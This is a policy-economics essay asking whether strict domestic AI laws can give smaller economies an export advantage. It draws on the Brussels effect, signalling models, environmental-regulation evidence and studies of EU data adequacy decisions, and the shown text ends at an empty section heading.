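# Can strict AI rules at home become an export advantage for smaller economies?

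## The claim and the premises it rests on

Governments usually defend rules on artificial intelligence (AI) as protection for the public. Some also defend them as trade policy, arguing that strict AI laws give a country's firms a reputation that foreign customers will pay for and attract companies that want to work under high standards. Opponents say the same rules raise costs, delay products, and drive firms and skilled people to countries with looser rules.

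The claim is older than today's AI systems. In 2018, the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs asked an expert group to find out whether Danish companies could turn responsible data use into a competitive advantage (*The Danish Government appoints new expert group on data ethics*, 2018). The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Transforming Canada into a Trusted Hub for AI Applications* calls for Canada to win investment the same way. In autumn 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argued that the right kind of regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). By contrast, CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, told the Canadian government that talent goes where researchers can ship products "without navigating bespoke compliance regimes" (CCIA, 2025).

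### Which rules, and which benefits

Much of this disagreement comes from loose use of the word "rules". Here, strict rules are binding duties on AI developers or users, backed by penalties and heavier than those in the country's main competitors. Clear rules let a firm know in advance what the law requires of it, and they can be strict or lenient. Voluntary guidance carries no penalty.

Evidence for one of these premises is often cited as evidence for another. In June 2026, after the United States restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, an Austrian minister proposed that the EU host the company. According to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, the minister offered "legal certainty, market access, capital" and suitable values. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, found it ironic that a regulatory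 regime long blamed for scaring companies off had become a selling point. But the selling point was predictability, and a lenient law that never changed would offer as much of it, perhaps more.

Denmark's pitch has the same problem. In *Denmark decides on ethical principles for businesses working with AI*, Invest in Denmark presents six government principles as a reason to regard the country as the preferred location for responsible AI. No statute backs the principles, so any business they brought in would count in favour of voluntary guidance. Singapore is also evidence for the voluntary approach, since it built its reputation on voluntary testing.

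The benefits also need sorting. A rule might affect exports (what the country sells abroad), inward investment (foreign money and firms coming in), AI use at home, or public safety, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. Canada's "AI for All" strategy, launched in June (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), lists trust first among its guiding principles and aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. Canada could reach that target using only American software, without selling any more licences abroad.

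A single rule can raise one of these and lower another. Suppose a country requires an outside audit of every hiring tool before sale. Employers there who had worried about lawsuits start buying such tools, so home use rises. But a local developer with mostly foreign customers now has to pay for an audit that none of them requested. It raises its price and loses a contract to a rival in a neighboring country, so exports fall.

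Strict AI rules give a country an export advantage if it sells more AI, digital or assurance services abroad than it would have under milder rules, after subtracting what the strict rules cost. (AI assurance means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that other people can rely on claims about them.) Rising exports alone are weak evidence of an advantage, because nobody can directly observe what the same country would have exported under milder rules.

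### The Brussels effect, and why small countries lack it

A smaller economy here is one whose home market is too small to make foreign firms adopt its rules worldwide. In practice, that means every economy except the United States, China and the EU as a bloc. Wealthy, technically skilled countries such as Britain and South Korea therefore qualify. Stevenson and da Mota compare populations in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*. The EU has about 450 million people, the United States 330 million and China 1.4 billion, so foreign companies accept the rules there, but Canada has no comparable leverage over them.

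Canada lacks the power that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad. It happens chiefly because firms that stay in the EU market find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make separate versions for other countries. The effect is de facto when companies change the products they sell outside the EU, and de jure when other governments write similar laws. The standard example of both is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the GDPR's rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere, and they count six countries that had already adopted similar rules.

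Their account of the mechanism breaks it into two decisions. A firm first asks whether the EU market is worth the cost of complying. If it is, the firm then asks whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or to build a second one for the rest of the world. It sells one version everywhere when

*A* − *a* > *B* − *b* − *F* − *D*

Here *A* is what the EU-compliant version would earn outside the EU, and *a* is the running cost of compliance on those sales. *B* and *b* are the same two quantities for a non-compliant version, *F* is the fixed cost of adapting that version to other countries' laws, and *D* is the cost of maintaining two products. Strict rules spread abroad when customers elsewhere don't mind the compliant version (*A* is close to *B*) and running two versions is expensive (*D* is large).

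Siegmann and Anderljung list five conditions that favour this outcome:

- a large market that multinational firms serve
- rules stricter than those elsewhere
- regulators able to write and enforce them well
- demand that does not collapse when price or quality shifts a little
- a high cost of making separate versions

On the first, they estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the global AI market. They also show why size is not enough. EU chemicals law spread because chemicals are traded globally, while EU rules on metals did not because metal firms mostly sell within their own region.

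Whether a multinational complies with a strict law depends partly on the size of the market. Suppose a firm earns $500 million a year worldwide, in proportion to market size, and the law costs $10 million a year to obey. In a market with 15% of world demand, the firm has $75 million at stake and complies. In a market with 1%, it has $5 million at stake and leaves, or never enters. A country of five million people, such as New Zealand, or forty million, such as Canada, can pass a strict law and hire excellent regulators, but it cannot make its market bigger. Its own start-ups find it much harder to leave than a multinational does, because their staff and first customers are there. A strict law in a small country therefore falls mainly on the firms it is supposed to help.

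Most exporters face the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It covers providers that sell AI into the EU, wherever they are based, and AI whose output is used there, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026); fines for the worst breaches reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The duties on "high-risk" systems, in areas such as hiring and credit, were due to apply in August 2026 but have been postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*.

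Scholars disagree about whether even the EU can repeat the GDPR's success with AI. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts it, mainly because of *D*. Data flows are hard to divide by country, but Crum argues that AI applications work more like plug-ins, so a car maker or an app developer can fit a different one for each market. Crum also finds the Act too procedural and open-ended for others to copy whole, and expects regulators to borrow pieces from one another. Siegmann and Anderljung had considered the same variable but were more hopeful, because some duties would force a developer to change a system early on, even at the training stage, and offering two versions would then require two development lines. Both views can be right about different duties, since a developer can easily switch off a label saying that a chatbot is a machine outside Europe, but would find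 it harder to confine a requirement on training data to one market.

Politics has also moved against Brussels. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, points to American and Chinese industrial policy and to the many governments that now want their own AI models. Toma adds that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's frontier computing capacity, and regulation cannot produce chips. That argument is more relevant to where AI companies locate than to whether they obey European law when they sell in Europe. Still, the American restrictions of June 2026 showed that a supplier's own government can cut Europe off. When that happens, Europe's threat to exclude companies from its market loses some of its force.

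The best evidence on the other side comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined the disclosures of 2,973 companies. Only 13% of them had any formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those mentioned the Act. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the firms citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU, which comes to about 96 firms, or 3% of the sample. Hajdari describes them as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but that can't be true of all of them, because a Californian company that sells AI in Germany does have one. Such a company's disclosure may show only that it obeys EU law in the EU, whereas the Brussels effect requires a change in what it does elsewhere.

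Other countries' laws are slightly more encouraging evidence for Brussels than company reports. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told a workshop at Ivey Business School that Peru and Vietnam had adopted AI laws closely modelled on the Act. Kamath and Teevan (2025), in *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, think the effect persists but is becoming more like partnership. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, leans towards yes but concedes that some American firms met earlier EU rules by making Europe-only versions. The effect for AI looks real but partial, and probably weaker than it was for privacy.

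None of this helps a smaller economy compel anyone to follow its rules, and such an economy may well have to follow another's. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how Guatemalan exporters must meet the Act to sell in Europe and may then lobby for the same rules at home, so that their competitors carry the same burden. But Siegmann and Anderljung briefly mention another mechanism, which is that customers may read compliance as a sign of quality. This mechanism does not obviously depend on the size of the country that wrote the law, and the case for strict rules as an export advantage has to rest on it or on other governments agreeing to accept the country's checks.

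### Seven premises

Spelled out, the case needs the following.

1. Buyers abroad value trustworthiness in AI but cannot see it for themselves. Bradford, whom Crum quotes, thought the EU might gain "a commercial advantage" if consumers prefer AI that meets high standards. Purchasing records in which buyers choose on price and performance alone would refute the premise. So would cheap tests that let a customer check a product directly, because then there is nothing left for a law to vouch for.

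2. Home law signals trustworthiness better than a private certificate does. Crum's reasoning is that companies cannot guarantee trust in their own products, so the state has to vouch for them through product rules and liability. Law also binds the sellers who would never have volunteered. The premise fails if a firm from a lightly regulated country, holding a good certificate from a testing company, wins the same contracts at the same price. It also fails if foreign buyers have no idea which countries' laws are strict, which seems quite possible.

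3. Foreign governments recognise that law. Recognition means that a foreign government accepts compliance or testing done in the exporter's home country as satisfying its own requirements. It could pay even if buyers cared nothing for trust, because it spares the exporter a second conformity assessment, the check that a product meets legal requirements before sale. Stevenson and da Mota observe that the big jurisdictions have each built their own assessments and audits and designed none of them to recognise anyone else's. If an exporter from a strict country goes through the same checks abroad as one from a lax country, this premise is false.

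4. The gains exceed the costs. Here a benefit can be perfectly real and still too small. Stevenson and da Mota put 85% of Canada's technology firms at fewer than ten employees, with no compliance staff to absorb another set of duties. The telling evidence would be exports that fall behind those of similar countries once the rules take effect, or compliance bills larger than any extra sales.

5. Firms stay, or come. Relocation means moving a headquarters, holding company or core operations abroad, and it can be partial. Departures count against strict rules only if the rules caused them. Among high-potential start-ups that Canadians founded in 2024, only a third kept their headquarters in Canada, by the figures that Stevenson and da Mota cite, yet Canada had no AI statute for them to flee. What would refute the premise is a rise in departures after a strict law, concentrated in the firms that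 the law covers.

6. Larger rivals do not copy the lead away. If strict law turns out to sell, a bigger market can adopt it and offer its firms the same reputation along with far more customers at home. This sits badly with recognition, since governments most readily accept foreign laws that resemble their own, and a law that resembles everyone else's gives nobody an edge. One answer is to share the lead. RUSI's *Collaborative AI Governance* is a proposal for middle economies to set the highest standards together, and Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects pressure towards clubs of like-minded countries, though also headwinds from their differing interests. The premise is in trouble if copying takes less time than winning customers does.

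7. Rules that sell also reduce the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the few developers able to build them. A country could have its export advantage without this, so it needs its own evidence. The buyer of a hiring tool pays for assurance that the tool does not discriminate. A model that helps a stranger attack a power grid harms people who were never party to the sale, and it is not clear who would pay extra to prevent that. To test the premise, one would compare the duties that exporters advertise with the duties that deal with dangerous capabilities, and an absence of overlap would sink it. So would a shortage of inspectors. Even the EU's AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to the New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises, and a smaller economy with no frontier developer on its territory might have neither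 the staff nor anyone to inspect.

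## Why a buyer abroad might pay for rules at home

The first two premises are that customers abroad value trustworthy AI but can't recognise it, and that they learn more from a supplier's home law than from a private certificate.

### Lemons and signals

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was the used car market, where a bad car is called a "lemon". The same reasoning applies to software that reads medical scans.

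Suppose a safe system is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs its supplier $80,000 a year to build and support. An unsafe system is worth $40,000 a year, because doctors have to recheck its work, and costs $30,000. Half the suppliers sell safe systems. A hospital would pay up to $100,000 for a system it knew was safe, but if it can't tell which systems are safe, it will pay at most the average value, $70,000. Suppliers of safe systems would lose $10,000 a year on each sale at that price, so they leave. Hospitals realise that only unsafe systems remain, and the price drops to $40,000.

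In Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, a signal restores the higher price if only good suppliers can afford it. On these numbers, a safe supplier will pay up to $20,000 for a certificate that lets it charge $100,000. An unsafe supplier makes $10,000 selling at $40,000 and would make $70,000 with a certificate, before paying for it, so it stays away only if certification would cost it more than $60,000. A demanding test can keep it away, because it would have to rebuild its product or fake the evidence. If certification is a paperwork audit that costs everyone $10,000, unsafe suppliers buy it too, so hospitals learn nothing from the certificate and the market unravels as before.

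Legal penalties can make even the paperwork audit a useful signal, because they fall only on firms that cheat. With the $10,000 audit in place, cheating is worth an extra $50,000 a year per contract. If the regulator catches one cheat in ten, the penalty has to reach $500,000 per contract to deter them. If it catches one in a hundred, the penalty has to be $5 million. According to the European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*, the maximum fine for breaching most of the Act's duties is 3% of worldwide turnover. The cheat in this example gains an amount equal to half its revenue, so a 3% fine would not deter it even if inspectors caught every offender. An order to stop selling the product or damages owed to injured patients might. In this model, a statute with many duties but few inspectors and modest fines is a weak signal.

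### Two suppliers, one hospital

A hospital might have to choose between AI suppliers from two other countries, with identical systems and staff. One supplier works under a strict AI law. The other's country has no such law, but the supplier is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023.

The ISO standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work, including who answers for it, how staff assess risks, and how they record and correct failures. Certification does not mean that any particular product is safe. An accredited body audits the company, checks it again each year and renews the certificate every three years. If the company misbehaves, the certifier can do no more than withdraw the certificate.

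If the hospital can test both systems on a few thousand of its own past scans with known diagnoses, it learns how accurate they are, and the law and the certificate add little. The law matters more for faults that appear after the purchase. For example, an update might make the system worse at reading images from older scanners. The supplier will probably notice before the hospital does, and has to decide whether to tell anyone. Under the strict law, the supplier risks a fine if it stays silent, and an inspector can demand the logs. An auditor paid by the supplier mostly sees what the supplier chooses to show. A patient who is harmed may also be able to sue in the supplier's home courts, if the law creates a duty to people who never signed the contract.

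Suppose such a fault has a 2% chance of occurring each year and would cost the hospital $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so a law that halves it is worth $10,000 a year to the hospital, or a tenth of the price of the safe system. If complying costs the supplier $15,000 per contract, the law benefits the hospital but still makes exporting less profitable.

The hospital could also get much of this protection through a contract that requires the supplier to report faults, open its logs and accept arbitration in a neutral city. A big hospital chain with good lawyers would get most of what the law provides even from the supplier that has only the certificate. So the law is worth most to small buyers who can't negotiate or litigate abroad, but they seem the least likely to know what a foreign statute requires.

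The law also has to cover what the supplier exports. The EU's AI Act would largely not apply to a European firm that built a system only for hospitals in Peru. A foreign buyer still benefits if the firm finds it cheaper to sell one compliant version everywhere, as in the Brussels effect.

The main objection to premise 2 is that a firm can buy the signal without the law, as the second supplier has done. Defenders of strict law reply that private labels are weakly enforced and that the firms being certified pay the certifiers. "Carbon neutral" labels are a fair parallel. Ozdemir Oluk, an economist at the University of St. Gallen, points out that these labels don't show how much of its emissions a company cut and how much it offset by paying for reductions elsewhere. Companies with very different records can therefore use the same label. The EU has adopted rules banning environmental claims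 that rely on offsetting, while the UK has issued guidance recommending disclosure.

I find the reply only half convincing, because it justifies much less than strict AI rules. A country could punish false claims about certificates and leave the rest of AI development alone. A firm from a lightly regulated country can also put itself under strict law by selling into the EU, and then tell the hospital that European regulators can fine the firm. A Canadian or New Zealand statute would have to compete with EU law, which far more foreign buyers have heard of.

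### What environmental rules did for competitiveness

Economists don't have decades of data on AI laws, but they do on environmental rules, where people made the same claim much earlier. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, argues that a balanced AI regime with legal certainty could build trust, speed adoption and so improve a country's competitive position. Michael Porter, a strategy professor at Harvard Business School, argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules often enhance a country's competitive advantage. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011) explain his reasoning in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*. Pollution is often wasted material or energy, so a firm that has to pollute less looks for the waste and may save more than it spends.

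Researchers test this idea in several versions. The weak version is that well-designed rules lead firms to innovate. The strong version is that this innovation more than repays the cost of complying. The narrow version is that flexible rules, such as taxes or targets that let firms choose their method, stimulate more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology. An export advantage depends on something like the strong version being true, because a firm can innovate and still lose money.

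Economists objected that firms chasing profit would already have found any such savings. Ambec and colleagues collect the answers. Some managers put off investments that cost money now and pay later. Firms also underinvest in research when rivals can copy the results. The answer most relevant to AI comes from a model of firms selling competing products of different quality. In that model, a minimum standard can leave every firm better off because none would have moved to higher quality alone. A rule that binds everyone could also solve a similar problem in lemons markets.

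The weak version has held up well. In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and found that regulation generally increased green innovation. But the effects can be small. In one early American study that Ambec and colleagues describe, a 1% rise in the cost of controlling pollution was associated with a 0.15% rise in research spending and no significant change in patents.

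The evidence for the strong version is weaker. In *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2011) used data on about 4,200 facilities in seven countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. They found strong support for the weak version, qualified support for the narrow one and none for the strong one. Stricter rules prompted innovation that improved business results, but the gain was smaller than the direct cost of the rules.

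Timing may explain some of this. Lanoie and co-authors, in a separate study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, found that productivity fell in the first year after rules tightened, recovered slightly in the second, and had more than made up the loss by the third and fourth. The effect was larger in industries that faced a lot of outside competition, which is encouraging for exporters. However, the gains came in the less polluting industries, and productivity fell in the long run among heavy polluters.

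The largest of these tests is less encouraging. *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, a 2023 European Central Bank working paper by Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, uses data on nearly three million firms in six countries from 2003 to 2019. It estimates each firm's emissions with a machine-learning model, since few small firms report them, and compares heavy polluters with light ones after rules changed. A large tightening cut the heavy polluters' productivity growth by a third on average over five years. Very large firms instead had gains after three years, probably because they could raise money and had done research before. If the same pattern holds for AI, it is bad news for smaller economies, because most of their technology firms are tiny.

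*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of countries or regions than in studies of firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, since the gains may go to firms other than those that bear the costs. The pattern could also arise because richer, faster-growing places adopt stricter rules. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the same literature and concluded that regulation harms trade and productivity in the short run, though the effect is small compared with general trends, and that the resulting innovation doesn't offset regulated firms'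 costs.

Few of these studies measure exports directly. Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues (2024) did so in *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness*, using data on 34 OECD countries from 1990 to 2020, and their result is the most favourable to advocates of strict rules. When a country's score on the OECD's index of environmental strictness rose by 10%, its share of export markets was about 1% higher one to three years later (a 2% share would become 2.02%). In their simplest model with the index, patents accounted for less than half of that link, which is odd if strict rules help exporters by encouraging innovation.

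There are reasons to discount the result. The index counts subsidies for clean technology as strictness, and subsidies can help exporters even without strict rules. When Fabrizi and colleagues split the index into its parts, prescriptive standards were associated with higher exports, while taxes and permits on their own were not. This is the opposite of what the narrow version predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with Benatti and colleagues' finding that prescriptive standards did the most damage to productivity.

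*On the green and innovative side of trade competitiveness* (Costantini and Mazzanti, 2012) found that environmental policies in the EU did not appear to harm manufacturing exports overall and helped exports of green goods. The closest AI equivalent of green goods is probably testing and auditing services rather than AI systems themselves.

All this evidence applies to AI only by analogy. Porter's savings come from using less fuel and material, and strict AI rules have no equally obvious waste to remove, although compulsory testing may catch expensive bugs. The pollution studies also offer little evidence on whether foreign buyers pay more for a product because of the law behind it. They do suggest that strict rules usually have a small net effect on competitiveness, so a government that promises a large effect from AI rules needs separate evidence for it.

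### Lead markets

Strict rules could also help exporters by creating early demand at home. A lead market is a country that adopts a design other countries later choose. Its firms make their early mistakes with domestic customers and have already built the product by the time foreigners want it. Rennings and Beise (2003), in *Lead Markets of Environmental Innovations*, studied wind power and fuel-efficient cars. In both cases one country moved first, others followed the same design, and the pioneer became a large exporter. The pioneer in wind power was Denmark, so a lead market, unlike the Brussels effect, does not need a large population.

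Rennings and Beise found that strict regulation created lead markets when a global trend in demand or regulation supported it. For AI, the closest thing to such a trend is the EU's postponed obligations for high-risk systems. A smaller economy that imposed similar obligations today would give its firms a head start, provided the EU's rules arrive in roughly their present form. If it wrote its own tests and no other country adopted them, its firms would have spent money learning something they couldn't use abroad. The head start may also be shorter than it was for wind turbines, because a rival can copy a documentation process much faster than it can copy a factory.

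### What buyers say and what they pay

Surveys about AI itself give premise 1 some support. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. Labels raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. They eased worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about performance, which matters most to a hospital buying a scan reader, were harder to address.

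Other evidence on labels is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on software that invests people's money, reviews earlier studies, at least two of which found that labels had no effect on trust. Another found that labels help only up to a threshold, beyond which an already trustworthy system gains nothing more. If that holds for countries as well, strict law would help an unknown start-up more than a supplier with a good name.

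People also like safety rules in the abstract. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in which 14,239 respondents saw descriptions of AI policies whose features varied at random, to isolate the effect of each feature. Making safety the objective raised a policy's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, while leaving the rules to technology firms lowered it by 2.9 points. The second result is weak support for law over private certificates, and it doesn't hold for AI in the workplace, where the penalty was 0.6 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Respondents were also choosing policies as citizens and didn't have to pay for anything.

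*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) gives more direct evidence on payment. Its respondents stated what they would pay for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a person. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for help with personal finance and $2 for mental health support. Each additional unit of trust in AI raised the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee by about half, which would turn four willing people in ten into five. But among those willing to pay, trust did not predict how much. In the lemons model a credible signal raises the price, whereas here trust seems to bring in more buyers at the same price. That could still increase exports, but it wouldn't cover compliance costs that rise with every sale. The survey also measured trust in AI generally, not trust in a supplier because of its home law.

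Survey answers are also an unreliable guide to what people buy, since respondents can overstate what they would pay without having to pay it. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, used a method that reduces this problem. Participants bid for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants, and the researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing that assistant got the subscription at cost. The bid decided whether a person bought but had no effect on the price, so the best strategy was to bid what the subscription was worth to them. The same design would test premise 2 well if the assistants were identical and participants were told only that one came from a country with a strict AI law and another had a private certificate.

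Much of what a smaller economy hopes to export goes to hospitals, banks and ministries, which buy through tenders, so evidence about consumers would not cover it. A tender may require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which allows a supplier to compete but does not earn it a higher price. Surveys of procurement officers would help, but as with consumer surveys, answers may not match choices, and an official who says that regulation matters may still award the contract to the cheapest bidder. Scored tenders would be better evidence, because they could show whether buyers ever give points for the law in a supplier's home country and whether those points change who wins.

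## EU adequacy decisions and what they did for digital trade

The best-measured test of premise 3, that foreign governments recognise a country's law, concerns personal data rather than AI. Since 2000 the European Commission has issued adequacy decisions for countries it finds protect personal data well enough to receive it from the EU without extra safeguards. Most of these countries are smaller economies, and economists have compared their trade before and after the decisions.

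### What an adequacy decision replaces

The EU restricts exports of personal data because a firm could otherwise escape EU privacy law by moving its files abroad. If a Paris insurer wants a call centre in Nairobi to handle its claims, the staff need to see customers' names, addresses and medical details, and merely giving them access counts as a transfer under the GDPR. Kenya has no adequacy decision, so the insurer needs some other legal tool for the transfer.

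The usual safeguard is a set of standard contractual clauses, a Commission template that the insurer and the call centre both sign. The insurer also has to assess whether Kenyan law would let the call centre comply with the clauses. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms may have to hire specialists to map where their data goes, pay for outside audits, and draft new clauses whenever they change what they do with the data. A multinational can instead adopt binding corporate rules, an internal code that data protection authorities have to approve. That code covers only transfers inside the group, so it would help the insurer only if it owned the call centre.

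Much of this paperwork costs the same whatever the size of the contract. If it costs $20,000, that is 10% of a $200,000 contract but 0.1% of a $20 million one, so removing it helps small exporters most.

An EU adequacy decision lets personal data move to the recognised country as if to another EU member state, without standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules. From there, the data can move to any other recognised country. The company sending the data from the EU still has to obey the rest of the GDPR.

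Adequacy decisions remove a barrier that the EU itself created by restricting transfers of personal data. A country can gain from this even if European customers know nothing about its privacy law, so the decisions are good evidence on the effects of regulatory recognition but almost no evidence on whether buyers will pay for trust.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

The European Commission decides whether a country's data protection is adequate. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining data adequacy*, it must weigh the country's rule of law and human rights record, including how easily public authorities can access personal data, as well as whether an independent regulator works in practice and what international commitments the country has made. The standard is protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Commission publishes a draft, the EU's privacy regulators give a non-binding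 opinion, representatives of the member states vote, and the Commission adopts the decision. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* explains that the European Parliament and the Council can later ask the Commission to withdraw a decision that exceeds its powers.

For Brazil, these formal steps took under five months. The Commission asked the regulators for their opinion in September 2025 and adopted the decision in January 2026, and Brazil recognised the EU the next day (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). The negotiations that come first can take much longer. Kenya's began in 2024 and ended only in November 2026, when both sides still had to adopt their decisions (Capital FM, 2026, *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal*). Kenya hopes the deal will bring it outsourcing work of the kind the Paris insurer has in mind.

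Adequacy decisions depend on political relations as well as law. In 2017 the Commission listed "the overall political relationship with the third country in question" among its criteria. It is also free to choose which countries it talks to, so a government can rewrite its privacy law to match the GDPR and never get a decision. The Commission's justice department runs the process, which keeps trade lobbyists at some distance but doesn't remove political considerations.

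In September 2026, the Commission's adequacy list included the European Patent Organisation and sixteen countries and territories, all of them smaller economies except the United States. The table lists every country decision, including two for the United States that are no longer in force. The last column shows whether Ferracane and colleagues had trade figures for the period after the decision.

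| Year | Country or territory | Trade figures? |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Switzerland | Yes |
| 2000 | United States (Safe Harbor, until 2015) | Yes |
| 2002 | Canada (commercial organisations only) | Yes |
| 2003 | Argentina | Yes |
| 2003–2010 | Guernsey, Isle of Man, Jersey, Andorra, Faroe Islands | No |
| 2011 | Israel | Yes |
| 2012 | Uruguay | No |
| 2013 | New Zealand | Yes |
| 2016 | United States (Privacy Shield, until 2020) | Yes |
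| 2019 | Japan | Two years |
| 2021 | United Kingdom, South Korea | No |
| 2023 | United States (Data Privacy Framework) | No |
| 2026 | Brazil | No |

Ferracane and colleagues say their study covers the 14 decisions from 2000 to 2020, but their trade figures, from an OECD database covering 1995 to 2020, leave out Uruguay and the five small territories. That leaves eight decisions, two of them for the United States. Although the main regressions have 143,901 observations, the evidence on adequacy decisions outside the United States comes from only six countries.

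### What the gravity model found

To measure the effect of recognition, economists need to estimate how much a country would have traded without it. The standard tool is the gravity model, named for its loose likeness to Newton's law. It predicts that two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. Economists can then check whether pairs of countries with a particular policy trade more than the model predicts.

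In simplified form, the version that Ferracane and colleagues use is

*X* = exp(*βA* + *γC* + *s* + *b* + *p* + *t*) × error

Here *X* is one country's exports to another in a given year. *A* is 1 if the pair consists of an EU member and a recognised country, and 0 otherwise. *C* is 1 if the EU recognises both countries. The other terms control for rival explanations. *s* covers everything about the seller that year, *b* everything about the buyer that year, *p* whatever stays constant between the two, such as distance or a shared language, and *t* a steady trend in their trade. The full model also controls for trade agreements and data treaties. If *β* is 0.08, recognition is associated with exports that are 8.3% higher, since exp(0.08) = 1.083.

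The term *s* absorbs anything that changes a country's exports to all its partners alike, including a stricter privacy law at home. This matters a great deal for the claim about export advantage, because *β* measures what recognition added to exports but leaves out any losses the law caused the country's exporters elsewhere.

Ferracane and colleagues ran the model in two ways and got different results. They first added up each country pair's trade in digital sectors (publishing, broadcasting, telecoms, IT services and electronic equipment). On this measure, the American arrangements raised trade with the EU by about 7–8%. The estimates for other countries' decisions ranged from 0.1% to 2.4%, and none was close to statistical significance.

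A further test in *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) includes every industry and compares digital with non-digital trade between the same two countries in the same year. For example, it compares growth in New Zealand's trade with Germany in IT services with growth in their machinery trade. In this test, the non-American decisions did show an effect. The published estimate is that adequacy raised digital trade between the EU and recognised countries by 7–9% relative to non-digital trade.

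People who cite the 7–9% gain often omit that it is relative to non-digital trade. A relative gain of 8% could mean that digital trade was 8% higher than it would otherwise have been, or that digital trade was unchanged while other trade was about 7% lower. Ferracane and colleagues rightly note that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but a government that hopes to sell more abroad cares about total trade, on which the decisions for smaller economies had no measurable effect.

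The estimate of zero may be too pessimistic. The term *t* removes any steady trend in a pair's trade, so if recognition works slowly, its effect will look rather like a trend and part of it will be removed too. The comparison between industries doesn't remove a separate trend for each industry, so it is better at detecting a slow effect but more likely to mistake an old trend for an effect of recognition. Ferracane and colleagues tested for that mistake by checking whether a decision predicted trade four years before it happened, and found that it didn't for countries other than the United States.

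The 7–9% estimate also depends on what counts as digital. Widening the category to include finance, professional services, education, health and drugs shrank the estimated effect of the non-American decisions to about 3%, which was no longer statistically significant. This may be because many of those services don't involve European personal data. But AI systems for hospitals and banks are sold into these sectors.

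The estimates also don't separate a partner's exports to the EU from its imports. A preliminary chart shows trade pulling ahead from the second year after a decision, but it plots the EU's exports to recognised countries. Easier data flows help a Berlin software company sell to Auckland and an Auckland company sell to Berlin, and only the Auckland company's sales would count towards an export advantage for New Zealand.

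The comparison between industries also controlled for trade agreements with binding data protection provisions. These agreements were associated with digital trade about 39% higher relative to other trade, several times the effect of adequacy. They had no significant effect in the model of total digital trade, so the 39% needs the same caution as the 7–9% for adequacy. Still, it suggests that a smaller economy might gain at least as much from negotiating such an agreement as from having its law recognised.

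### Gains that depended on the United States

Because data can move onward between countries the EU recognises, recognition might also raise trade between two of them, such as Argentina and Israel. Ferracane and colleagues call this the club effect, which *γ* measures in the equation.

One study found that digital trade between the United States and other countries with EU adequacy decisions was about 8–9% higher while a data arrangement between the EU and the United States was in force. It found no significant gain in trade among the other recognised countries.

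A likely explanation is that American companies handle much of the data transfer. In an earlier version of the study, Ferracane et al. (2023) suggested that an American firm spends less on safeguards when it outsources data work to a country with EU recognition. They also estimated that about 7% of digital trade, measured by value added, had shifted towards recognised countries and away from other sources. ITIF's *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023), from a Washington think tank that is critical of European privacy policy, treats the result as a reason for the EU to cooperate with the United States. The result is less welcome for a smaller economy, because part of the trade gain from its privacy law depends on a deal between two much larger powers.

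### Argentina, New Zealand and Israel

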